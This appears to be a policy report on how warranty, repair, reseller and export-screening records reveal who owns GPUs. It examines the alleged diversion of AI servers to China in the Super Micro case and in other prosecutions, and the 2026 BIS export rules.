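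Labels can also become separated from the hardware they identify. People can move a label from one machine to another. Tom's Hardware's *Retailer ships RTX 5090 with missing GPU and memory chips to customer* describes how some workshops remove the GPU chip and memory from a card and solder them onto a different board. The serial number then stays with the original board, which can no longer compute anything.

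### What a repair adds

When a card fails under warranty, its owner asks the manufacturer or seller for a return merchandise authorisation (RMA), which is permission to send it back. The resulting file normally holds the owner's name and contact details, the serial number, proof of purchase, a description of the fault and the address for the repaired card. If the company sends a replacement, the file should also hold that card's serial number.

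A repair return provides a better record of ownership than most sales do. The card may have passed through several companies since the original sale, which may have been two years ago, but the return address is where somebody wants it now. The receipt adds the shop's name and the date of sale, which the board partner may not have had before.

Without the replacement card's serial number, the company can't trace ownership past a repair. Suppose a studio returns card A and receives card B, and the manufacturer repairs A and sends it to a gamer whose own card has failed. A list that still has A at the studio is wrong about both customers. The company needs to record each repair as two dated changes of owner.

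How much a company learns also depends on its warranty terms. If cover starts on the date of purchase, the owner has to produce a receipt. If it starts when the card leaves the factory or warehouse, the company can work out the expiry date from the serial number and may never ask where the owner bought the card. A transferable warranty gives later owners a reason to contact the company. A warranty that applies only in the country of sale discourages owners elsewhere from getting in touch, so cards that have crossed a border are likely to be missing from the company's records.

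EVGA's transferable warranty depended on the shipping date, so a second owner could contact EVGA, which would then learn who had the card. Its extended warranty covered only original purchasers with proof of purchase from an authorised reseller. One forum member pointed out that a second owner could keep the extended cover only by pretending to be the first. Strict terms can therefore both keep second owners out of the warranty records and lead to false names in them.

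Sellers also handle some repairs themselves. Because the Vietnamese shop gave a one-month warranty, a buyer with a faulty card would have gone back to the shop first. When a shop collects faulty cards and sends them to the manufacturer together, the RMA may list the shop's name and address instead of the owner's.

### Who is missing from the files

Registration lists include only owners who chose to register, and repair-return (RMA) files include only those whose cards broke and who sent them back. A board partner knows its overall registration rate because it knows how many cards it made, but it does not know the rate for each kind of owner. A gamer may register to get a longer warranty, while a company with fifty cards may keep the invoice and register none of them. An outside analyst would have to guess both registration and failure rates, because board partners have little reason to publish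 figures that would help their competitors.

An invented example shows how much the guess matters. Gamers own 90,000 cards of one model and small AI companies own 10,000, or 10% of the total. Each year 2% of the gamers' cards fail and the gamers return 80% of those, or 1,440 cards. The companies run their cards day and night, so 6% fail. If they return half of the failed cards, they account for 300 returns, or 17% of the total. If they return only a tenth, perhaps because they replaced the coolers and voided the warranties, they account for 60 returns, or 4%. The files could therefore make the companies' share of cards look nearly twice its true size or less than half of it, depending only on how many failed cards the companies return.

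Defects also make repair returns a less reliable guide to where GPUs are. Klotz mentions in *Nvidia's Priority Access program reportedly kicks off* that in early 2025 some buyers of the RTX 5090, 5080 and 5070 Ti had to return their cards because the GPUs lacked some of the units that write finished pixels to memory. A faulty batch like this produces a burst of returns from wherever the manufacturer shipped it, which an analyst could mistake for a concentration of owners.

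RMA files are much better at revealing owners with many cards. If each card has a probability *p* of producing a return in a year, and failures are independent, the chance that an owner of *n* cards appears in the files at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a 3% return rate, someone with one card has a 3% chance of appearing in a board partner's return records. An owner of ten cards has a 26% chance, and an owner of 200 has a 99.8% chance. If the owner of 200 returns cards at half that rate, the chance is still about 95%. At the 3% rate, splitting the 200 cards evenly among four brands would lower the chance to about 78% at each board partner, but the owner would almost certainly appear in at least one partner's records.

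This is encouraging for anyone trying to map dispersed computing power, because an owner of 200 cards matters far more than an owner of one. But a single return does not reveal the other 199 cards, so the analyst would need to notice repeated returns from one company or address, or ask the company how many cards it has. Owners who repair cards themselves, buy them without a valid warranty or prefer not to draw attention would still be missing from the records, however many cards they own.

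### Selling to a known account

Registration and repair identify a GPU's owner after the sale, whereas Nvidia's Verified Priority Access programme identified the buyer beforehand. Nvidia began testing it in 2022, when GeForce RTX 4090 cards were scarce and hard to buy at the recommended price. It chose users of GeForce Experience, its program for gaming PCs, and sent each a notification with a unique link. The link led to a partner shop such as Best Buy in the United States or Scan in Britain, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Begins Testing Verified Priority Access Program for GeForce RTX 4090*.

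Nvidia then opened the trial to applications. Its *Continuing The Verified Priority Access Trial Program* told users to sign up with their GeForce Experience account, which had to have been created on or before November 15, 2022. Each invitation let the user buy one card while stocks lasted.

Nvidia knew which account it had invited with each unique link, and the shop knew who paid and where to deliver the card. If the shop kept the link's code with the order, the two companies could match an account to a sale without scanning a serial number, but only for invited customers.

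Nvidia brought the programme back in February 2025 for the Founders Edition RTX 5090 and 5080, the versions it sells under its own brand. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Priority Access May Be Your Best Shot* reports that applicants had to live in the United States and have an Nvidia account created by January 30, 2025, the day the cards went on sale. Successful applicants could buy one card each. Klotz writes that they were emailed an invitation to a page where only the person invited could buy the card they had requested.

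Nvidia did not publish its full criteria. Benzinga's *Nvidia takes on scalpers by offering RTX 5090, 5080 Founders Edition GPUs* reports that Nvidia used an algorithm to assess applicants' use of GeForce Experience and the newer Nvidia app, to pick out loyal users and exclude likely scalpers, who buy scarce products to resell at a profit. An old account with a history of playing games is harder to fake in bulk than a name and email address. The cut-off date also ruled out accounts that scalpers created after Nvidia announced the programme's return in February.

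Other companies ran looser versions. The retailer Newegg drew lots for the right to buy certain cards, and Zotac offered cards to active members of its channel on the chat service Discord. Zotac judged people by their behaviour in the chat, so it could favour real enthusiasts without establishing anyone's legal name.

The same approach would suit a seller who wanted to know where powerful GPUs were going, but Nvidia selected buyers for a different purpose. It favoured people with a record of using gaming software, so small AI companies and research groups were unlikely to be among the buyers. The programme also covered a limited number of cards, and HotHardware found resellers on eBay asking far more than the recommended price, so every successful applicant had a good reason to sell.

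## Super Micro and the customer records of computer builders

Computer builders and their resellers have some of the best existing records of who owns GPUs. A company that buys a finished workstation or server usually stays in touch with the seller for years so that it can get the machine repaired, whereas a gamer who buys a graphics card may never deal with the shop again. The prosecution of three men linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, shows how misleading these records can be when a customer wants to deceive.

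### What builders keep

Puget Systems builds workstations near Seattle for people who edit film, design buildings or run AI models. It offers technical support for the life of each machine, so its staff need to know what is inside. The company also publishes component failure rates, separating failures in its own workshop from failures after delivery. To calculate those rates, it has to link each part, and any later fault, to a particular machine. A builder that also scans the graphics card's serial number during assembly can tell which customer received that exact card.

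Dell organises its records around the service tag, a code of seven letters and digits that identifies one computer. The tag is printed on a label and stored in the machine's firmware, so software can read it, unlike the serial numbers of most gaming cards. Dell links the tag to the support contract and the parts it originally installed, so its staff can look up how many GPUs a workstation had when it left the factory. If the owner adds another GPU later, the tag stays the same and Dell may never find out.

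The buyer of a used Dell computer can submit an ownership-transfer form with the service tag and both owners' details, and then use whatever support remains. Buyers have a good reason to send in the form while the machine is fairly new, but hardly any once the support has expired.

Manufacturers often learn the end customer's name even when they sell through resellers. Under deal registration, a reseller tells the manufacturer which organisation it hopes to sell to. In return, the manufacturer gives that reseller a better price than it gives rivals who approach the same organisation later. The manufacturer may therefore have the final owner's name in its system even if the server passes through both a distributor and a reseller. But the reseller registers the deal before the sale, and some deals shrink or fall through.

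A value-added reseller such as CDW can know more about one client's hardware than any manufacturer does. It may install GPUs, attach the client's asset labels and supply a spreadsheet that matches each label to a serial number and an office. It also sells several brands, so if a client has ten Dell workstations and two Super Micro servers, the reseller may know about all twelve, while each manufacturer knows only about its own.

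| Record | What it shows about the GPUs | When it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Build sheet | Model and number in each machine, sometimes serial numbers | When the owner adds or removes a card |
| Delivery record | The first address | When the machine moves |
| On-site repair contract | The building where the machine runs, and a contact there | When the contract ends or the owner moves the machine without saying so |
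| Repair history | Where the machine was on a certain date, and which parts a technician replaced | Gradually, until the next repair |
| Ownership-transfer form | The old and new owners | At the next sale, if nobody sends in another form |
| Lease or loan | Who pays, who legally owns the machine and often where it is | After the last payment |

An on-site repair contract records where a GPU runs, which is the biggest gap in ordinary sales records. If the animation studio in the earlier example had bought on-site repair, the contract would list the data centre outside London, because a technician has to know which building the server is in. An accurate address matters even more when the contract promises a repair within hours, because the manufacturer has to keep spare parts nearby.

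Financing creates another set of records. A leasing company owns the equipment until the lease ends, so it normally keeps a list of the machines and often requires the customer to ask before moving them. In the United States, lenders and leasing companies commonly file a public notice to warn other creditors of their claim, naming the borrower and describing the equipment. An outside analyst could read these notices without help from any builder. Some list serial numbers, but others cover "all assets" without identifying any GPUs.

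These records are better than a shop receipt mainly because most of the buyers are organisations with a registered name and an accounts department. Each renewal, repair or lease payment also gives the seller a chance to correct an old address. Customers benefit from the correction too, because a technician sent to the wrong address can't repair their server.

### The servers sold to Company-1

That incentive disappears when the customer is hiding where the machines are. In March 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged three men with conspiring to send Super Micro servers to China without the required US licences. Its press release, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, names Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan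 office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

Prosecutors say a company in Southeast Asia, which they call Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The servers often went from the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1, which allegedly sent many of them to China. According to the indictment, the defendants and their partners used false records and non-working replicas to make it look as if Company-1 still had the servers.

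Super Micro's sales records contained some warning signs. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*, reports that Company-1 was the manufacturer's 11th-largest customer in fiscal 2024, with $99.7 million in purchases. Prosecutors say that servers worth at least $510 million, about five times that full-year total, went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

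As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. In December 2024, Nvidia asked Super Micro and other large sellers to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia, according to press reports cited in City of Hialeah Employees' Retirement System's *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026), a shareholder lawsuit by a Florida pension fund.

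The same complaint quotes Super Micro's chief financial officer telling investors in May 2025 that China had accounted for less than 1% of the latest quarter's sales. That figure can match the company's invoices and still be a poor guide to where its servers are, because a sale to Company-1 is invoiced as a sale to Southeast Asia wherever the servers go afterwards.

### Sales, labels and counts

In August 2025, Super Micro audited Company-1's warehouses. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers. Gerut gives the same number for three warehouses, citing a text message that Sun allegedly sent to Liaw. Prosecutors say the units on display were replicas and the real servers had already gone to China.

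Even if the count of 2,107 servers had been honest, the auditors would have needed a list of the servers that should have been in those three warehouses that day to tell whether any were missing. The count probably covered only part of what Company-1 bought over the two years. If those servers had accounted for the full $2.5 billion, each would have cost about $1.2 million, at least twice the normal price of an eight-GPU server with the chips named in the indictment. Some of the purchases may have come after August, and the auditors may not have meant to count everything.

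The government doesn't routinely have such a list either. Avellar and Grunewald note that export licence applications and shipping declarations show how much a customer has received in total, not how much it still has. US record-keeping rules for exporters don't generally require inventory logs. The exception is for pre-approved data centres, which must keep logs and report twice a year.

A record of sale, a label and a count on site are separate pieces of evidence, and each can be wrong in a different way. The record of sale may be right about who ordered and paid for the servers but wrong about who will use them. A serial-number label proves only that someone attached it to a box or a machine. A count establishes how many objects looked like servers on one day, and its reliability depends on who did the counting. In this case, according to the indictment, the auditor was elsewhere, being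 entertained at Company-1's expense.

Checking the paperwork, the labels and the warehouse helps much less if the same people can tamper with all three. Suppose each check has a 10% chance of missing a diversion. If the checks are independent, the chance that they all miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If one group prepares everything being checked, the chance may be close to 10%, as with a single check.

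A running server provides evidence that is harder to fake. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check whether the equipment works and look for signs of tampering with the labels. They also discuss measuring how long a chip takes to answer trusted computers at known locations, which gives an upper limit on its distance from them. Neither method helps much with real servers still in their boxes, although several hundred million dollars' worth of unopened servers would itself be a reason to ask questions.

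Repair records could provide another check. If 5% of servers need a new part each year, a customer running 2,107 of them should make about 105 repair requests a year. A customer that makes none may have its own engineers and spare parts, may not have plugged the servers in yet, or may no longer have them. The builder already has the data to compare the customer's requests with those from similar customers before it sends anyone to a warehouse.

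### Pleas, denials and the company's reply

Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). His trial moved from November 2026 to March 2027 after a grand jury ordered Super Micro to produce documents that his lawyer said might help the defence. EconoTimes now gives his next court date as May 3, 2027, and reports that Chang, whom prosecutors called a fugitive in March, was still at large at the start of December.

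Sun also pleaded not guilty at first, but then made a deal with prosecutors. Freifeld (2026) reports in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* that he pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, according to the court docket. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to November 12. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) lists the four counts as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The first three match the charges announced in March.

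Sun's plea establishes his own guilt on those counts, but it does not prove that Liaw or Chang is guilty or that every detail in the indictment is true. Sun must provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, so a jury may hear his account at Liaw's trial. He is due to be sentenced on September 8, 2027.

Super Micro is not a defendant. In *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (2026), its chief executive said that the company appeared to be a victim of schemes that had deceived its compliance team and federal authorities. In August 2026, the company announced that an investigation led by independent directors had found no evidence that any current member of senior management knew of the alleged diversion (Supermicro, 2026). The company had also dismissed or otherwise disciplined employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies or code of conduct.

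The investigation also did not find that Super Micro had directly sold controlled products to known restricted parties or locations. Sales records are good evidence for such a statement because they list direct customers. They are much weaker evidence of where those customers send the servers next, which is the issue in the criminal case. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) notes that the company gave few details of what the investigators had found. An earlier internal review in 2024, when the alleged scheme was already under way, examined 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to get around export controls or knew of any diversion.

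### Small companies with nothing to hide

Most owners of GPU workstations and small servers, unlike Company-1, have no reason to lie to their builder about where the machines are. An architecture practice with twelve workstations, for example, gets them repaired sooner if it gives the right address. For such customers, the main problem is that records become incomplete as machines age.

Suppose a reseller has sold 200 eight-GPU servers a year for five years, each with a three-year support contract. All 600 servers from the latest three years are still under contract, as are 30% of the 400 older ones, because their owners renewed. The reseller therefore has current support records for 720 of the 1,000 servers, or 72%.

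It would do better at mapping computing power, because the missing servers are old. If the speed of new GPUs doubles every two years, the 720 servers provide about 85% of the total computing power. The figure would be lower if owners of newer machines often cancelled their contracts or moved servers without telling the reseller.

With records like these, a reseller could fairly easily list its clients with more than, for example, fifty GPUs, along with the models, sites and purchase dates. It could also distinguish an office with two GPUs in each of thirty workstations from a company with sixty GPUs in one server room. The difference matters because GPUs in one room are much easier to use together for a large AI computation. A distributor that knows only that sixty GPUs went to a reseller can't tell these cases apart.

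The reseller would still not know what the client bought elsewhere. A small AI company might get its first workstation from Puget, a server from Dell and a second-hand machine from a firm that was closing down. Companies that buy gaming cards and assemble their own machines are the hardest to find. They have no builder, service tag or on-site repair contract, so an analyst would have to go back to the records of shops and board partners.

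## Export screening by chip makers, distributors and resellers

Computer builders keep customer records mainly so they can repair machines. Sellers that ship powerful GPUs out of the United States must keep a second set under rules from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. These rules push sellers to ask who will use the GPUs and where, which ordinary invoices often leave out. But the strictest rules apply only to fast GPUs, and a sale inside the United States creates no export file.

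### One export order, step by step

Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur orders two servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, from a reseller in Texas. The reseller has to do roughly the following.

| Step | What the seller stores | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the product and check whether it needs a licence | The product's export control number and a copy of any licence application | The seller; BIS also holds the application |
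| Screen the parties against government lists | The names it checked, the date and the result | The seller; BIS on request |
| Collect an end-use statement | A signed form with the end user and the purpose | The seller, sometimes its suppliers; BIS on request |
| Look for red flags | Emails, notes and the buyer's answers | The seller; BIS on request |
| File the export declaration | A copy and a confirmation number | The seller, BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs |
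| Keep the records for five years | All of the above | The seller; BIS on request |

Classifying a product is usually easy, because manufacturers publish the control numbers of their products. AI chips such as the H100 have the number 3A090, and computers built around them have 4A090. Since November 2026 the reseller has generally needed a licence to send either to Malaysia, so it also sends BIS an application naming the buyer, the final recipient and the end user.

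For the screening step, Avellar and Grunewald name the Entity List (organisations that need a licence for some or all US goods), the Treasury's sanctions lists, the Denied Persons List, the Unverified List and the Military End-User List. Software can check a customer against all of them in seconds, but it compares names, so a company founded last month by someone on a list will probably pass.

The biggest gap in ordinary sales records is the location where the servers will run. A seller can ask for that address in an end-use statement, but the buyer fills in the form, so the address may be inaccurate.

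BIS publishes a list of red flags to help sellers judge the answers. A customer may be reluctant to explain what the product is for, or want a product that doesn't suit its business. It may offer cash for something most buyers would finance, name a freight company as the final destination, or turn down routine installation and maintenance. A seller that sees a red flag can still make the sale, but it has to ask questions and hold the shipment until it gets a satisfactory answer. The maintenance flag is particularly useful for GPUs, because a customer who refuses on-site repair also keeps the server's builder from learning where the server is.

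The export declaration, officially called Electronic Export Information, is the only document in the table that routinely goes to the government whether or not the product needs a licence. It lists the exporter, the final recipient, the destination country, the value and the quantity. It also has a code for whether the recipient is a direct consumer, a government body, a reseller or something else, so an analyst could at least separate GPUs that had reached a user from those bound for resale. It has no field for GPU serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald note that the government keeps the declarations confidential for commercial and national-security reasons.

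Many GPUs never appear in these declarations. An exporter normally doesn't have to file one if the goods need no licence and each type of product in the shipment is worth $2,500 or less. The GeForce RTX 4090 gaming card launched at $1,599, so an American shop that posted one to a gamer in Japan would not have had to file a declaration. The declarations also cover only goods that leave the United States. Most graphics cards are made in Asia, and a board partner that ships a pallet from Taiwan to a distributor in Germany files nothing with the US Census Bureau.

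Sellers must keep their files on each sale for five years after the export, or after the last re-export they know about. Nvidia began shipping H100s in autumn 2022, so sellers may start deleting their first H100 files in autumn 2027, when many of those GPUs will still be running. Until then, the company that made each sale holds the files. BIS has the authority to inspect them, but Avellar and Grunewald found it unclear how systematically BIS does so.

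### Which graphics cards exceed the limit

The export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

The seller uses whichever number format gives the highest TPP and ignores "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the advertised speed. The RTX 4090 performs about 330.3 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 330.3 × 16, or about 5,285. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

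In October 2023, BIS announced a limit of 4,800 on total processing performance (TPP), and Nvidia listed the RTX 4090 among the affected products, alongside its data-centre GPUs. Two months later, Nvidia launched the RTX 4090 D for China, with about a tenth fewer processing cores and a TPP of about 4,700.

Cards for gamers and workstations only have to score below 4,800 to avoid needing a licence. Chips designed or marketed for data centres can need one at much lower scores if they pack a lot of performance into a small area. The following scores come from multiplying Nvidia's published speeds.

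| Card | Use | Approximate TPP | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,300 | Yes |
| GeForce RTX 4090 D | Gaming, for China | 4,700 | No |
| GeForce RTX 5080 | Gaming | 3,600 | No |
| GeForce RTX 5090 | Gaming | 6,700 | Yes |
| GeForce RTX 5090 D | Gaming, for China | 4,750 | No |
| RTX 5000 Ada | Workstation | 4,200 | No |
| RTX 6000 Ada | Workstation | 5,800 | Yes |
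| RTX PRO 5000 Blackwell | Workstation | 4,100 | No |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | Workstation | 8,000 | Yes |

Only the top one or two cards of each generation exceed the limit, so export screening produces detailed files on a small share of the 11 or 12 million graphics cards that manufacturers ship each quarter. The limit also applies to each card and not to each buyer. A company could import a hundred RTX 5080s, with a combined TPP of about 360,000, without one controlled product in the order. By that measure it would own as much computing power as 23 H100s. (It would get less use out of them for large AI models, because gaming cards have less memory and slower connections to one another.)

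### What a seller has to know

A reseller that ships a controlled server without the required licence can face civil penalties even for an honest mistake. Its liability for what the customer does next is narrower. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are responsible for a later resale only if they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert the chips.

BIS's definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and BIS can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided them. Sellers must not "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to discourage customers from saying how they will use the product.

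Each resale leaves the original seller knowing less about where its GPUs end up. Suppose Nvidia sells GPUs to a server builder, which sells a server to a distributor, which sells it to a reseller, which sells it to a company that plans to send it to China. Nvidia sees an order from a famous manufacturer, the builder sees one from a famous distributor, and the distributor sees one from a reseller that has paid its bills for ten years. Only the reseller deals with the company that plans to send the server to China. If that company lies convincingly, none of the four sellers has knowledge in the legal sense, and all of them may have done everything the law requires.

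Sellers who ask more questions take on more work, because they must follow up on any odd answer. This gives sellers a reason to ask little, which is presumably why BIS banned self-blinding.

Foreign resellers are liable too. According to Avellar and Grunewald, BIS can fine them on its own authority, and the Justice Department can seek their extradition. But investigators often have the most trouble checking the resales that most need it, because they may need the other government's cooperation to see a foreign company's books.

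The rules sometimes stop a sale. Prosecutors allege that in October 2023 Tommy Shad English ordered servers from a California company on behalf of a business in Thailand. NTD's *Chinese National and 2 US Citizens Charged* reports that 600 of the servers contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China, that English signed a notice certifying that the servers were not going there, and that he paid more than $20 million in January 2024. He then asked the seller to add two associates, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly, to the email thread. 3DTested's *Three individuals charged with attempting to break US sanctions on AI chips* reports that the seller noticed that Zheng's company was in China and that nobody from the Thai company was on the thread.

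The order fell through because the chip manufacturer could not verify a legitimate end user in Thailand, according to Help Net Security's *Mission to smuggle $170 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed*. English allegedly tried again in April 2024, seeking 500 servers with another Thai company and another signed certificate, and failed again. Requiring certificates did not hinder the alleged scheme, which failed because somebody tried to confirm the end user independently, helped by a careless email.

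ALX Solutions was founded shortly after the chip controls began in October 2022. It was itself the exporter, so there was no honest seller to flag suspicious orders. The Department of Justice found that ALX had made at least 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, plus one in December 2024. Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025) adds that, according to the department, the companies ALX shipped to never paid it.

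An investigator can easily see that mismatch by comparing the export records, which list the recipients, with the payment records, which show who really wanted the chips. But the alleged exports continued until July 2025, so well over two years passed before anyone made the comparison and acted on it.

### Sales inside the United States

US export law applies to a domestic sale if the seller knows that the buyer will export the goods illegally. Otherwise, the seller needs no licence, has no duty to collect an end-use statement and files no declaration, so the government learns nothing about the sale.

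Prosecutors say a Florida group used this gap. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) names four defendants: Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen. Ho and Li owned Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never took part in a property deal despite its name. Raymond owned an Alabama electronics company that allegedly supplied Janford and others with Nvidia GPUs for illegal export.

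256 Today's *Huntsville man arrested in scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* reports that Raymond ran a company called Bitworks, and that the indictment describes his company as a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia GPUs. According to OODA Loop's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China*, Bitworks bought the hardware legally and sold it to Janford. The manufacturers' records would therefore be accurate, but they would end at an authorised dealer in Alabama.

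The group allegedly sent 400 A100 GPUs to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Investigators stopped two more shipments, one of ten HPE supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 separate H200s. The defendants allegedly received $3.89 million from China, far less than the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case. A small AI company buys on about that scale, so a sales analyst who saw only the totals would have no reason to notice Janford.

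The buyer's name was a warning sign. An order for hundreds of AI chips clearly doesn't suit a property company's business, and an honest dealer who read the purchase order should have asked about it. Prosecutors allege that the dealer was part of the conspiracy. All four defendants are presumed innocent unless convicted.

The second case is about eighty times larger. An FBI investigation led to the arrest on October 1, 2026 of Greg Lui, who owns a technology company in the San Gabriel Valley, near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced a three-count indictment accusing him of smuggling servers to China using false paperwork and shipments through third countries. *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) identifies those countries as Malaysia and Singapore. If an American supplier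 delivered servers to Lui's company in California, that sale needed no export declaration. Lui's company would have been responsible for the first declaration, and prosecutors accuse him of using false paperwork.

Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, sees the same pattern in four recent prosecutions, where buyers bought the chips legally from US suppliers and diverted them further down the supply chain. One would expect this if the checks at the first export sale work reasonably well, because smugglers would then prefer to export the chips themselves.

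A domestic buyer can legally and openly have foreign owners. On November 25, 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified two such customers, RiCloud AI and Aivres, both with Chinese ownership. Kommersant's *CBS* (2026), a Russian summary of the investigation, says that RiCloud belongs to Shenzhen-based Yuxing InfoTech and that its status as a preferred Nvidia partner gives it priority access to chips. According to Faisal's *CBS Investigation* (2026), Nvidia's public filings class sales to RiCloud as domestic. That label is correct because RiCloud is in San Jose, but it doesn't identify the company's owner.

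Aivres shows the limits of screening by name. Kommersant reports that it used to be called Inspur, like its Chinese parent, and changed its name after the US government blacklisted companies in the Inspur group in March 2023. Aivres itself was not blacklisted, and it has Nvidia's highest partner status. A search of the blacklist for its new name would have missed the link to its parent that ownership records would have shown.

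Some of the chips left California. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that some US companies with Chinese owners later leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia. Kommersant cites a *New York Times* estimate that Aivres exported about $3 billion of computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips to the region between April 2024 and February 2026. The recipients included Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud computing company. AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026) reports that the US government has not accused RiCloud or Aivres of wrongdoing.

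Janford differs from these companies because the government may have had no accurate document at any stage. Exports on Aivres's scale should have produced declarations naming the recipients, which the government could have read.

### How reliable the checks are

Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of export documentation checks as low and of enhanced know-your-customer (KYC) checks as medium. "Low" means an opponent with moderate resources can defeat the check alone. "Medium" means the check provides real assurance, but a sophisticated opponent can still get around it. The opponents they had in mind were state-backed organisations, firms that buy through shell companies, and brokers set up to supply forbidden destinations. The ratings are their own judgement, not test results.

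The rating is low because documents can be forged, owners can be hidden, and there are too many resellers abroad for anyone to follow every chip. Avellar and Grunewald think the realistic use of documentation checks is to confirm that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to forbidden customers.

Enhanced KYC works better because sellers check the buyer's answers against other records. Sellers now mostly collect a company's name, address, incorporation date, declared affiliations and accounts. For high-risk orders, Avellar and Grunewald would also have them ask for the parent companies, ultimate owners, directors, intended use and address of the computers. Sellers would then compare the answers with corporate filings, using commercial databases such as WireScreen. They can still miss a well-hidden owner if the database is outdated or incomplete. Because the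 check happens before the sale, it also can't detect a customer who resells the servers a year later.

The RiCloud and Aivres cases suggest that Avellar and Grunewald's medium rating for ownership checks is about right. CBS found the two companies' owners from corporate filings and court records, which a compliance department could also have read. The same check on Janford would have found two owners living in the United States and no listed company behind them. Comparing the order with Janford's line of business would have exposed it, but Avellar and Grunewald rate that simpler check low because a smuggler can easily set up a company with a more plausible name.

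They also propose that accredited auditors check whether sellers do their KYC work. Sellers would upload a report on any customer that bought more than a certain number of controlled chips in a year, and BIS would compare the reports with licences and export declarations to find missing reports. Without this comparison, a seller could avoid scrutiny by not reporting that a customer had passed the threshold. The comparison would not help with domestic sales, which have no export declaration.

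Most export screening falls to companies because BIS is small. The administration has requested $450 million for the bureau in fiscal 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even that would leave it short of resources.

### The 2026 rules

In January 2026 BIS began to review, case by case, licence applications to sell somewhat older AI chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China. Among other conditions, the Chinese buyer had to have compliance procedures that included screening its own customers, partly to keep unauthorised users from renting the chips remotely. This moved some of the KYC work to the buyer, which deals with the users directly. It also required the American seller to vouch for checks that it can't easily observe.

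The next change affected many more sellers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on November 19 and requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Shipments to companies with a US headquarters or parent can qualify for an exclusion, but the exporter has to report them.

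Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand appear repeatedly in the prosecutions. Before the change, a smuggler who declared a Malaysian buyer often needed no licence, at least on paper. Now somebody has to apply for one and name an end user for BIS to check. The reports on US-owned sites abroad will also create a new record. These requirements don't apply when Janford or a more careful successor buys GPUs inside the United States, but they do make it riskier to export them afterwards.

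The November rule also requires a licence if the exporter knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, which is about 760 H100s or 2,270 RTX 4090s. Linked data centres count together. The rule also covers later changes of use or ownership, so a data centre that starts with American customers and takes on Chinese ones may need a licence. Small clusters are far below the threshold, but for large ones an exporter will have to find out who its customer's customers are.

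### What Nvidia says it knew

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, accepted at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, 2026, that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He thought the diversion happened further down the supply chain, after computer manufacturers had bought the chips and built them into systems for data centres and cloud companies. When a senator asked about people who rent computing power from those companies, Huang replied that "they're not my customers" and said that knowing the end users was a real problem.

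In his written testimony, Huang (2026) said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them to China or would divert them. He wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia was still investigating. He described a global team that examines sales for red flags, a new chief compliance officer, a new board committee on export controls and a system called Fleet Intelligence, which helps verify where chips are. But he argued that no company could stop smuggling alone. A Justice Department official told *Newsweek* the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

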